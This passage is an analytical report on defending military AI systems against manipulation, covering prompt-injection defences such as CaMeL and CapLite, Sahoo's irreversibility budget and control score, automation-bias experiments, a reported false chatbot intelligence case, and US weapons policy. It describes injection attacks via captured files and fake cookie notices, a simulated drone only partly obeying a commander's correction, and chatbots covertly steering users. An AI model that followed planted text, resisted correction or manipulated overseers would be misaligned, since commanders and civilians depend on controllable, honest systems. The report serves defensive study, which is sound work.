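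Suppose an analyst asks such a system to list the military sites mentioned on the captured laptop. The planning model writes a program that opens each file and adds any sites it finds to a list. The hidden passage in the fuel ledger cannot make the system redirect a drone, because the program contains no such step. The passage might still make the reading model describe a clinic as a headquarters. The software would record that this description came from a captured file, so a rule could keep it out of the target database until a person approved it. But if the analyst had asked only for a summary, the false description could appear on the screen.

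*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated a related weakness in agents that operate a computer screen. A planning model wrote out the possible branches in advance, such as closing a cookie notice if one appeared. An attacker could disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice and make the agent click on it. The agent still followed its plan, but false information led it to the branch the attacker wanted. The team left out CaMeL's rules on the use of data because a click has no fixed meaning, so this was close to a worst case. But a military plan with the step "if the battery has left, fly through the valley" would have the same weakness, since an enemy would only have to make it appear that the battery had left.

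### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

The table shows how often agents completed ordinary tasks when not under attack, and how often attacks succeeded. Xu and colleagues tested the small models, and Du and colleagues tested the others.

| Test and agent model | Tasks completed without a defence | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without a defence | Attacks that succeeded with CaMeL |
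|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 86.0% | 42.5% | 62.5% | 0.2% |
| AgentDojo, 15 mostly small models | 59.4% | 24.9% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4.1 | 68.3% | 0% | 53.7% | 0.2% |
| DTap, GPT-5.4 | 80.7% | 68.7% | 38.7% | 28.4% |

AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel and messaging. CaMeL stopped almost every attack there but more than halved the number of tasks that agents completed. Small models often failed to write a program that would run.

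In AgentDyn's open-ended tasks, the right next step depends on what the agent finds. An agent that has to plan before reading is badly suited to them, and the agent tested with CaMeL completed none. *ActGuard* (2026) reports the same result for a different model under attack. Intelligence work often resembles AgentDyn more than AgentDojo, because one report leads the analyst to the next.

DTap produced the opposite pattern. Agents completed most of their tasks, but more than a quarter of attacks succeeded. This may be because some of DTap's attacks tamper with the descriptions of the agent's tools, which a planning model has to trust.

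CaMeL is also slow. According to *AttriGuard* (2026), AgentDojo runs using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 165 seconds with CaMeL and 11 seconds without it.

All of these measurements come from teams promoting other defences, who had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo as comparable to an undefended agent's. Tallam and Miller give it a completion rate of 67 percent, but they cite an unrelated paper for this figure. Nikolaou and colleagues, who built on CaMeL and had no reason to make it look bad, found that it completed 49 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks with a small Anthropic model. A loss of between a third and a half of ordinary tasks therefore seems a reasonable estimate for AgentDojo, with much larger losses on open-ended work.

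### Successors in 2026

CaMeLoT, a program built by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan before CaMeL runs it. CaMeL's rules judge one action at a time, so they cannot easily require an agent to confirm which computer is infected before isolating it. CaMeLoT converts the plan into a map of every order in which its steps could happen, then searches the map for a path that breaks a rule. In one test, it caught all seven unsafe plans, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The researchers had written these plans to break rules that CaMeL mostly cannot express, so the test demonstrates what the extra check can do but gives little evidence of how often it would matter. The check did not make the agent noticeably more useful, and CaMeLoT completed 51 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks.

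Xu and colleagues' design, CapLite, comes closer to approving one exact action. The agent has to commit to every action that changes something before it reads any outside material. Ordinary code then allows each action only if the recipient, amount, object or destination appears in the user's request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, and CapLite processed less than a fifth as much text as CaMeL. But agents using it completed only 28.1 percent of ordinary tasks, compared with 59.4 percent without a defence.

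CapLite does not stop planted text from influencing dates, times and the wording of messages. In an office that might mean a meeting on the wrong day, but in a targeting system it could move an approved strike to an hour when the building is full of people. CapLite also works best when the user already knows what the action should affect. In targeting, the software often proposes the coordinates, so CapLite would have to ask the officer to confirm nearly every target.

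### The irreversibility budget

In *The Controllability Trap*, published in March 2026, Sahoo (2026) proposes an irreversibility budget to limit the combined effect of a military agent's actions. Each action a has a score ι(a) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that people can fully reverse it and 1 means that they cannot reverse it at all. The total after t actions is

I(t) = ι(a₁) + ι(a₂) + … + ι(aₜ)

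The commander sets a budget, B. When I(t) reaches B, the agent must stop and ask a person for new authorisation. Ten actions that each score 0.5 would use up a budget of 5.0, while searching a database would use none of it. The agent must also show its planned actions and how much of the budget it expects them to use, so that the commander can intervene before the agent reaches the limit.

A group of agents also has a shared budget. In Sahoo's example, eight drones have 5.0 each, or 40 in all, but the group may use only 25, so the drones would have to stop after using an average of about 3.1 each. The shared limit prevents many small actions by different drones from adding up to something no commander approved.

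The budget cannot replace approval of the most serious actions. Sahoo scores sending a weapons-release authorisation at 1, so a budget of 5.0 would by itself allow five of them. Adding up scores also assumes that actions do not make each other worse. Moving a guard unit and sending a convoy down the road it was guarding might each score 0.3, but together they could lead to many deaths. Sahoo has the agent keep the running total, although procurement agencies must verify that it cannot bypass the limit. It would be safer for the gate to keep the total, since an adversary may have manipulated the agent.

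Du and colleagues have tested a similar system, RATION, which counts an agent's actions and compares the total with past runs of similar tasks. If the total is unusually high, RATION holds the next action and prompts the agent to reconsider. It then raises the limit by half, for example from 8 actions to 12 and then 18. This slows a manipulated agent but does not stop it for human approval, though Du and colleagues suggest that a deployed version could request the user's approval.

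On AgentDyn, adding these cumulative limits to RATION's other rules reduced the attack success rate from 5.9 to 1.4 percent, but it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 63.6 to 57.3 percent. On part of DTap, the limits did not change the attack success rate. RATION counts actions and text but does not measure how reversible each action is, so these results are only indirect evidence for Sahoo's budget.

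### A control score for eight drones

Sahoo also proposes a score for how much control people have over a group of agents at a given moment. It combines six measures, each from 0 to 1:

- how closely the agents' interpretation of orders matches what the commander meant
- how much their behaviour changes when the commander corrects them
- how closely their assessments match the commander's
- how much of the irreversibility budget remains
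- how recently the commander and the agents confirmed the situation with each other
- what share of the agents are responding and behaving as ordered

The control score is the lowest of the six measures, so a good result on one cannot offset a bad result on another. Above 0.8, the mission continues normally. Between 0.6 and 0.8, the commander monitors it more closely, and between 0.4 and 0.6, the agents may take only reversible actions. Between 0.2 and 0.4, they need explicit authorisation for each action, and below 0.2, they return to base or follow another safe routine. Software outside the agents enforces the tightest restrictions.

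Sahoo illustrates the score with an invented mission in which eight surveillance drones watch a disputed river crossing.

| Minute | Event | Score | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The mission begins | 0.92 | Normal operation |
| 23 | False sensor data leads three drones to report a valuable target | 0.64 | Closer monitoring |
| 28 | The commander tells the drones to disregard it, but one only partly complies | 0.58 | Reversible actions only |
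| 33 | The commander resets that drone's assessment of the target | 0.71 | Closer monitoring |
| 45 | The commander confirms the state of all the drones | 0.86 | Normal operation |

The score drops to 0.64 because the drones have become much more confident than the commander that the target is real. At the start, a gap of 0.05 between their confidence and the commander's gives a score of 0.95 on this measure, so 0.64 implies a gap of 0.36. Five minutes later the gap widens to 0.42, which brings the overall score to 0.58.

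The partly compliant drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 percent of its sensor time away from the supposed target. It scores 0.67 on the correction measure, so this measure does not determine the overall result. Sahoo seems to calculate that score on a more lenient scale than the scores for the same measure at minutes 0 and 33. On the stricter scale it would be 0.40, at the edge of the level where every action needs authorisation.

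In the scenario, the commander already suspects that the target is false, but Sahoo does not explain why. The suspicion matters because the assessment measure detects disagreement, not error. If the false data had also convinced the commander, there would have been no gap, and the score could have stayed above 0.8 while everyone prepared to attack the wrong place. The supply ship case was similar because the officer and the software agreed. A high control score therefore cannot replace separate evidence.

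Nobody has tested the thresholds in a real or simulated operation, and Sahoo acknowledges that the measures need calibration. Some of the measures may be very hard to obtain. The commander would have to state a numerical confidence in each important assessment and update it during a battle. Someone would also have to quantify the difference between what an order meant and how an agent interpreted it. Sahoo accepts that the extra work could overload operators.

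An adversary could also attack the score itself by feeding the drones data that conflicted with the commander's assessment. This could push the score below 0.6 and restrict the whole group to reversible actions, even if no drone were damaged. Sahoo suggests keeping the thresholds secret and varying them at random within approved limits. This would make such an attack harder to plan, but could also leave the commander unsure when the drones would stop.

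## How well people catch false or manipulated recommendations

An authorisation gate stops a false recommendation only if the approver rejects it. Experiments and real incidents suggest that people often accept false recommendations, especially when they are short of time and the software is usually right. The same evidence gives some idea of what helps people notice them.

### The Chinese cargo ship

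In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) made the case public on 18 September in the CNN article *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii and concerned the ship's cargo manifest. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about the manifest, and the chatbot, drawing on open sources and secret signals intelligence, wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied both kinds of material, while other accounts mention only that the chatbot combined them. If the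 chatbot found some of the material itself, a reviewer would have had more trouble retracing how it reached its answer.

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that military decision-makers are used to trusting documents in this format. The formatting added no evidence and apparently hid the fact that the central claim had come from a chatbot.

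Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and two others said military aircraft were already in the air, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the intelligence more closely, discovered the chatbot's mistake and called off the boarding.

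CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. That distinction may not matter much, since a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial ones. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the ship's name and the exact date have not been published. According to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, nobody has disclosed which checks the report went through before it reached the boarding force, or whether the analyst knew that the chatbot had misread the material.

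All these accounts derive from CNN's, which relied on four unnamed people, so the wide coverage is not independent confirmation. Special Operations Command Pacific and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN. AFP's *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* adds that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’* attributes the remarks that the report was "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war" to one source, while The Indian Express attributes them to different people. The remark about war is an opinion, and Perfil notes that there is too little public evidence to tell whether a boarding would have led to a clash with China.

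Official investigators may settle some of this. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to get unrestricted access to the case, according to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*. The senators relied on public reports too, so their letter does not corroborate CNN's account.

### What stopped the boarding

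If CNN's account is right, several people missed the error before someone caught it. The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer, and others passed on the report and planned an operation around it. They may each have assumed that someone earlier had checked the manifest.

The officials who caught the false report seem to have succeeded because they went back to the underlying information. The Indian Express describes them as more experienced analysts, and Perfil reports that they found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. A commander who read only the finished report would have had little chance of finding the mistake. None of the accounts explains what prompted the officials to check. If they acted on one person's hunch, the case is weak evidence that the next false report will be caught in time.

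The case is also better evidence of how people catch errors than of how they catch attacks. The original intelligence was presumably sound, so it contradicted the chatbot's answer. Checking the original intelligence could also expose a prompt injection, since a summary corrupted by planted text would conflict with the rest of the material. But if an adversary had forged the manifest, the officials would have found that the original and the report agreed.

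One source told CNN that similar false outputs had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. Nobody has published how many there were or how many of them reviewers missed. Several sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, and officials said there was no single standard for verifying the tools' output. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian casualties or attacks on friendly forces, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*.

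### Experiments with wrong advice

Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other evidence should raise doubt. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some with an automated aid and some without. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly only 59 percent of the time, although their other instruments displayed everything they needed. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97 percent of the same events. When the aid gave a recommendation that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65 percent of the time.

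In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested a much larger group, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a first identification, received a suggestion said to come from a person or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most.

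This pattern is awkward for the Pentagon, whose January 2026 strategy calls for giving AI tools to about three million military and civilian staff. Many of them will know only a little about AI. But Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public who had no training in aircraft recognition and faced no consequences for mistakes.

Neither experiment involved an adversary. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook and colleagues, 2024) comes closer to testing manipulation because the researchers deliberately supplied bad advice. Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to launch a simulated drone strike. A robot or on-screen agent gave an opinion chosen at random. When it disagreed with them, participants reversed their judgement in most cases. Their first answers were right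 about 70 percent of the time, but their accuracy fell to about 50 percent after the advice, no better than chance.

The task was deliberately uncertain, and people who do not trust their own memory can be sensible to defer to a machine. Professionals working in their own field should be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested this with 27 radiologists, who assessed breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong.

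| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the scans when the advice was wrong. Users could come to trust a backdoored model in the same way, after a long run of good answers before the trigger appears.

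A newer trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), tested whether training solves the problem. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI. They could consult a language model's recommendations on six written cases but did not have to use them. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. Despite their training, these doctors scored 73 percent on average, compared with 85 percent for those who received sound recommendations.

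An attacker could also use a model to persuade people to make the wrong choice. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss decisions with a chatbot, which in some cases had hidden instructions to steer them towards harmful options. In financial decisions, about 60 percent of people with a manipulative chatbot shifted towards a harmful option, compared with 36 percent of those with a neutral one. For emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 and 13 percent. If a planning assistant has been manipulated, an officer who questions its recommendation could face the same kind of persuasion, because the assistant would also write the answers.

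None of these studies tested officers reviewing real targets. Those officers might have more time, colleagues to consult and a stronger reason to be careful. But the experiments were easier than the real task in another respect, because wrong advice was common. In the medical studies' test cases, 30 percent of the suggestions to the radiologists and half of the recommendations to the misled doctors were wrong, so participants had repeated chances to become suspicious. A military reviewer might see hundreds of sound recommendations before a manipulated one.

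### Patriot batteries in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. On 2 April a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, which the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile.

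According to the British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, the battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent an electronic query to identify the aircraft but got no response, probably because of a fault in the Tornado's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked the wider air picture that could have contradicted the software. Their training had focused on recognising general threats and gave too little attention to spotting false alarms.

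The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a 2005 review of Patriot's performance that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army trained its operators to trust the software. That approach made sense against a heavy missile attack, but in the main phase of the war coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. At that ratio, even a small rate of misclassifying friendly aircraft would produce more false threats than real ones.

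These were accidents, but an adversary who wanted to cause a similar shootdown would try to create the same conditions: a plausible false track, a crew with no other source of information, and very little time.

People can also misread accurate information. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew believed the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's computer records show that it was climbing. Human authorisation does not prevent such mistakes, and an adversary may need to do little to convince a tense crew that it is under attack.

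### The false nuclear alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Data from a training scenario had got into the live warning system. Fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, though the president was not on board. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars that would have detected a real attack directly. The sensors had registered no missiles, and the alert ended.

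Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had less information when a Soviet satellite system reported an American launch on 26 September 1983, followed by four more. Ground radar could not yet have confirmed or ruled out an attack. Petrov knew that the system was new and thought it unlikely that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He reported the warning as a false alarm. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches.

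The officers in 1979 checked the warning against separate evidence, a procedure any warning centre can adopt. Petrov relied mainly on his judgement of what a real attack would look like, and he later admitted he had not been sure. An adversary could defeat his reasoning by simulating a hundred missiles instead of five. The 1979 procedure is harder to defeat because the attacker would have to falsify the satellite and radar data as well as the screens.

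AI could weaken this protection if it merges the data before anyone sees it. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI across the nuclear enterprise may create false confidence in the information that reaches leaders, and recommends that governments also examine the risks in supporting conventional systems and sensors. An officer who receives one combined assessment may no longer be able to check each radar separately. Keeping officers' direct access to the raw readings would preserve the check that worked in 1979.

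### The warning before the school strike

In the strike on the school in Minab, review failed even though someone seems to have had the right information. Semafor reported that people, not AI, were to blame. According to the Azerbaijani news agency Report (2026), CNN had reported that US commanders went ahead after ignoring a warning that the intelligence was badly out of date.

The senators' letter describes the same strike differently, citing public reports that an AI targeting platform had relied on outdated geographical data. Both accounts could be true if the software used an old record that people had failed to correct. Nobody has independently established what part the software played.

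If CNN's account of the warning is right, better information alone would not have saved the school, because the warning also had to reach someone who could stop the strike and would treat it as a reason to wait. In the ship case, the doubts did lead to a cancellation. A rule that suspends approval until someone resolves a warning about old data would leave less to the judgement of a busy commander.

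### How much time reviewers have

US forces struck about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Suppose ten teams review 1,000 proposed targets in a day, each team works continuously, and each target needs only one team. The time available for each target is

10 × 24 × 60 ÷ 1,000 = 14.4 minutes

This is enough time to compare a recent photograph with a map, but probably not to order a new drone flight or find out whether three reports share one source. It also leaves no time for handovers or a second look at a difficult case. Giving each target an hour would take 42 teams working around the clock, or 125 teams on eight-hour shifts.

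At the war's average of about 340 targets struck a day, ten teams would have 42 minutes for each target. But reviewers also have to examine the proposals they reject. If the software proposed three targets for every one struck, the teams would be back to about 14 minutes per proposal.

The average also doesn't show how reviewers could divide their time between targets. They might approve an isolated radar station in two minutes and spend an hour on a building in a town. An adversary who knew this would try to make a false target look like an easy case.

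### Why careful reviewers seem to be wrong

Suppose one recommendation in 1,000 is manipulated, and reviewers catch 80 percent of these but wrongly reject 5 percent of the sound ones. The table shows the result for 100,000 recommendations.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulated | 20 | 80 |
| Sound | 94,905 | 4,995 |

Only 80 of the 5,075 rejections are correct, or about 1.6 percent. In general, if m is the share of recommendations that are manipulated, c the share of those that reviewers catch and f the share of sound ones that they wrongly reject, then

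share of rejections that are correct = mc ÷ [mc + (1 − m)f]

Reviewers who learn how their decisions turned out will find that about 98 in every 100 of their refusals were wrong. Commanders may complain about lost opportunities, while there is no visible evidence of the strikes that the reviewers prevented. Reviewers could naturally conclude that they should approve more. An officer who approved everything without reading it would even be right more often, 99.9 percent of the time compared with 95 percent for the careful reviewers.

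That measure weights all mistakes equally. The careful reviewers prevent 80 manipulated strikes but also make 4,995 wrong refusals, or about 62 for each strike prevented. This is easily worthwhile if a wrong refusal means bombing an empty depot a day late and a manipulated strike might hit a hospital. It may not be worthwhile in air defence, where one wrong refusal could lead to the loss of a ship.

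The 80 percent catch rate is probably optimistic for something so rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for particular objects in cluttered images resembling baggage scans. People missed 7 percent of these objects when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one in 100 did. Reviewing a target is a different task, but if reviewers similarly became less alert and caught only half of the manipulated recommendations, just 1 percent of their rejections would be correct.

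### Separate sources and better training

The case for giving reviewers a separate source of information is strong, since such a source ended the 1979 alarm and the Patriot crew lacked one. Checking the original intelligence also stopped the ship boarding, although that check depends on the original being genuine. The separate information has to arrive within the time available, so an armed force that allows 14 minutes per target would need the second set of images ready before the review starts.

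Having reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's recommendation might also help. This is unlikely to be enough alone, because participants in Holbrook and colleagues' experiment abandoned judgements they had already made. But a recorded disagreement could go automatically to a second person, who would learn, for example, that the reviewer had originally seen a civilian building where the software reported a headquarters.

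Training has a more mixed record. The very experienced radiologists resisted bad advice about twice as often as beginners, but 20 hours of instruction did not protect the doctors in Pakistan. The content of the training may matter more than its length. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey found that people checked an automated aid more thoroughly if they had experienced its failures during training, though some still followed its wrong diagnosis later. Practice with false tracks might have made the Patriot crew more doubtful when their system misidentified a Tornado.

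The senators want professional standards to ensure that no intelligence product agencies circulate contains AI-generated errors. No catch rate in these experiments comes close to that. A more realistic standard would require analysts to mark which claims came from an AI system and attach the source material, so that a reader would know a chatbot had read the ship's manifest and could check it themselves.

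### Fewer approvals and planted test cases

Reviewers would have more time for each decision if they had fewer to make. Ten teams sharing 200 decisions a day could spend 72 minutes on each. The number is easiest to cut when a gate also covers harmless actions, such as database searches or routine supply orders, which software could handle under fixed rules. Cutting it is much harder when all 1,000 requests are for strikes. Grouping them into 200 packages would reduce the number of signatures but not the amount to check, so the choice is between more reviewers and fewer strikes.

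An armed force could instead have one team screen everything and send only doubtful cases to a second team with different sources. If both teams had the error rates in the earlier example and made their mistakes independently, the second would reject 64 of the 80 manipulated recommendations it received and about 250 of the 4,995 sound ones. About 20 percent of final rejections would then be correct, instead of 1.6 percent, and far fewer sound recommendations would be rejected. But out of every 100,000 recommendations, 36 manipulated ones would go through instead of 20. This arrangement suits an operation in which rejecting sound recommendations has serious consequences. Where a mistaken strike would be catastrophic, either team should be able to reject a recommendation on its own.

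Planted test cases address the rarity of false recommendations more directly. Airport security services already insert images of fictional weapons into baggage scans to keep screeners alert. A headquarters could mix 20 false recommendations into each day's 1,000 real ones. Reviewers who caught 80 percent would find 16 of them, and about a quarter of all their rejections would be correct. They would also soon learn whether they had judged each planted case correctly, which rarely happens with a real target that nobody strikes. The extra work would reduce the time available for each target only from 14.4 minutes to 14.1.

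The tests would also measure the catch rate, which commanders otherwise have to guess. If reviewers caught 80 of 100 planted cases over five days, commanders could estimate the true rate at roughly 72 to 88 percent. A falling rate could show that reviewers were tired or had too many targets to review, before a real manipulated recommendation got through.

Putting false targets into a live system is dangerous, as NORAD found in 1979 when training data reached its screens. The gate would have to be unable to release a planted target, even if every reviewer approved it. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests, especially if the same few people write them. And reviewers who score well have shown only that they can catch the deceptions their own side has thought of, while an adversary may use different ones.

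## What military and nuclear rules require

Armed forces can give their reviewers more time and separate sources of information, but few rules require them to. US policy does not require a person to approve each strike, and several nuclear weapons pledges cover the decision to launch but not the warnings that lead to it. Governments mostly use separate rules, some of them unfinished, to protect AI systems from manipulation.

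### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last rewritten in January 2023, is the main US policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires developers to design weapons so that the people in charge of them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, cited in *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), explains that this means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why forces use a weapon, not manual control of it. A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

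An officer could therefore comply by sending a drone to hunt missile launchers in a valley for an hour, without seeing any target before the drone attacked it. This is advance authorisation, and a decoy could still draw an attack the officer never considered. The word "appropriate" is also vague. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

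Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before use in operations. They approve a type of weapon, not its individual strikes. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review for an urgent military need, and Congress now requires the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days. Some systems need no senior review, including supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden or mass attacks.

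The directive includes some protection against manipulation. Developers must test weapons against adaptive adversaries and build in cybersecurity and safeguards against tampering. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses its communications must not select new targets by itself. But the directive excludes cyber capabilities, so it would probably not cover the Army's planned hacking agents.

### The overdue revision

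On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an updated directive that accounts for AI's progress, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA* reports that his memo gave the Pentagon 90 days, so the deadline was 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revision by early December, and the 2023 text seems to remain in force. It may have made changes privately, since the law requires it to brief Congress on any revision but not to tell the public.

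Military planners have meanwhile moved ahead of the directive. In April the Pentagon approved new targeting doctrine without announcing it. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report. The person would then be "on the loop" instead of "in the loop". The passage comes from a chapter on the future, so it does not authorise such systems today.

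Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This goes further than the directive requires, but the Pentagon could easily abandon a statement made to a reporter, and the official did not define a critical decision. In October Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months later an internal memo set deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon may therefore organise a command around these weapons before it publishes new rules for them. The definition of autonomous weapons is also in dispute. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions instead of replacing them.

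### The gap on decision-support systems

Directive 3000.09 covers a missile that homes in on a target chosen by a person, but not the software that recommended the target. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Anderson-Samways call this a critical gap. They think policymakers presume that such software preserves human judgment as long as a person makes the final decision, and have therefore neglected it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think the system has already shaped that decision by determining which targets and options the person sees.

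They illustrate this with a target that is about to move. An analyst asks the system for new strike options that use only aircraft already nearby. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and updates its estimate of civilian harm, and the analyst, the commander and a military lawyer weigh that estimate against the risk of losing the target. If an adversary had corrupted the estimate, all three people would be relying on the same wrong number, and a rule requiring three approvals would not help much.

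Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the directive to make a named person accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets, and to require operators to review each target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also want legal reviews of the software and readable records of its reasoning. They propose more spending on security, including a pilot data centre built to resist intrusion and automated tools to find and repair manipulated models.

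Reviewing every target at every stage would take many more people. If ten teams had 14.4 minutes for each target and each target needed three reviews, they would have only 4.8 minutes per review. Records of a model's reasoning would help investigators, but a manipulated model might produce a misleading record, and the memo does not explain how to check that a record reflects the model's actual reasoning. The memo's evidence comes from laboratory failures that could plausibly occur in military systems. The case for closing the gap holds however often they occur there, because a corrupted recommendation can kill as many people as a corrupted weapon.

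### Do existing law and command responsibility cover it?

The opposing view is that no gap exists, because the law of armed conflict binds the people who use force, whatever tools they use. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Relying on a computer does not relieve an officer of that duty. Commanders can also be criminally responsible if they knew or should have known that their subordinates were committing war crimes and did nothing. A separate rule for software might weaken this accountability by suggesting that the software shares the blame.

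This approach works well for deciding who must judge a strike, but less well for dealing with manipulation. Under the law, officers are judged on the information reasonably available to them at the time. If an adversary planted a convincing false record and the officer checked it as well as circumstances allowed, the strike may have been lawful even though it killed civilians. Command responsibility may not apply either, because an honest mistake is not normally a war crime. These general duties also do not specify how a contractor should protect training data or which logs a headquarters should keep.

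Congress could add such duties without treating the software as a weapon. A bill from the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026), which has not become law, would create a category of "high-consequence" AI that includes intelligence support for lethal targeting, cyber operations, nuclear command and decision support in time-sensitive operations.

### The January 2026 strategy and the security rules Congress passed

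Hegseth's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 prioritises speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote his statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means roughly that a system pursues the goals its users intend. He also called for the department to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to examine them, and for contracts to allow any lawful use.

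A month earlier, Congress had passed security requirements in the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law. Section 1513 orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning, tampering by adversaries and insider threats. The Pentagon must then apply it to contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI. This binding duty to address manipulation is not limited to weapons. But the Pentagon must weigh the framework's security benefits against how much it would slow AI down, and Basumallik and colleagues expect the Pentagon under Hegseth to favour speed.

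Section 1533 requires a standard way of assessing AI models by June 2027 and assessments of major systems by January 2028. By then, the department may have replaced many of its current models. A major system is one with at least 500 users a year. Maven qualifies easily, but a specialised tool used by 50 planners would not, even if it influenced more dangerous decisions.

### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

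The demand to allow any lawful use led to the public dispute with Anthropic, which objected to mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

Anthropic's position on weapons rested mainly on reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in February 2026 that the leading models were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them that way would endanger troops and civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

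Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department did not want weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company could dictate how it makes operational decisions. The two sides therefore disagreed more about who should set the limit than about what weapons should do at present. This disagreement matters in practice because Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons that pass review, so a promise to stay within the law does not guarantee that a person will approve each attack.

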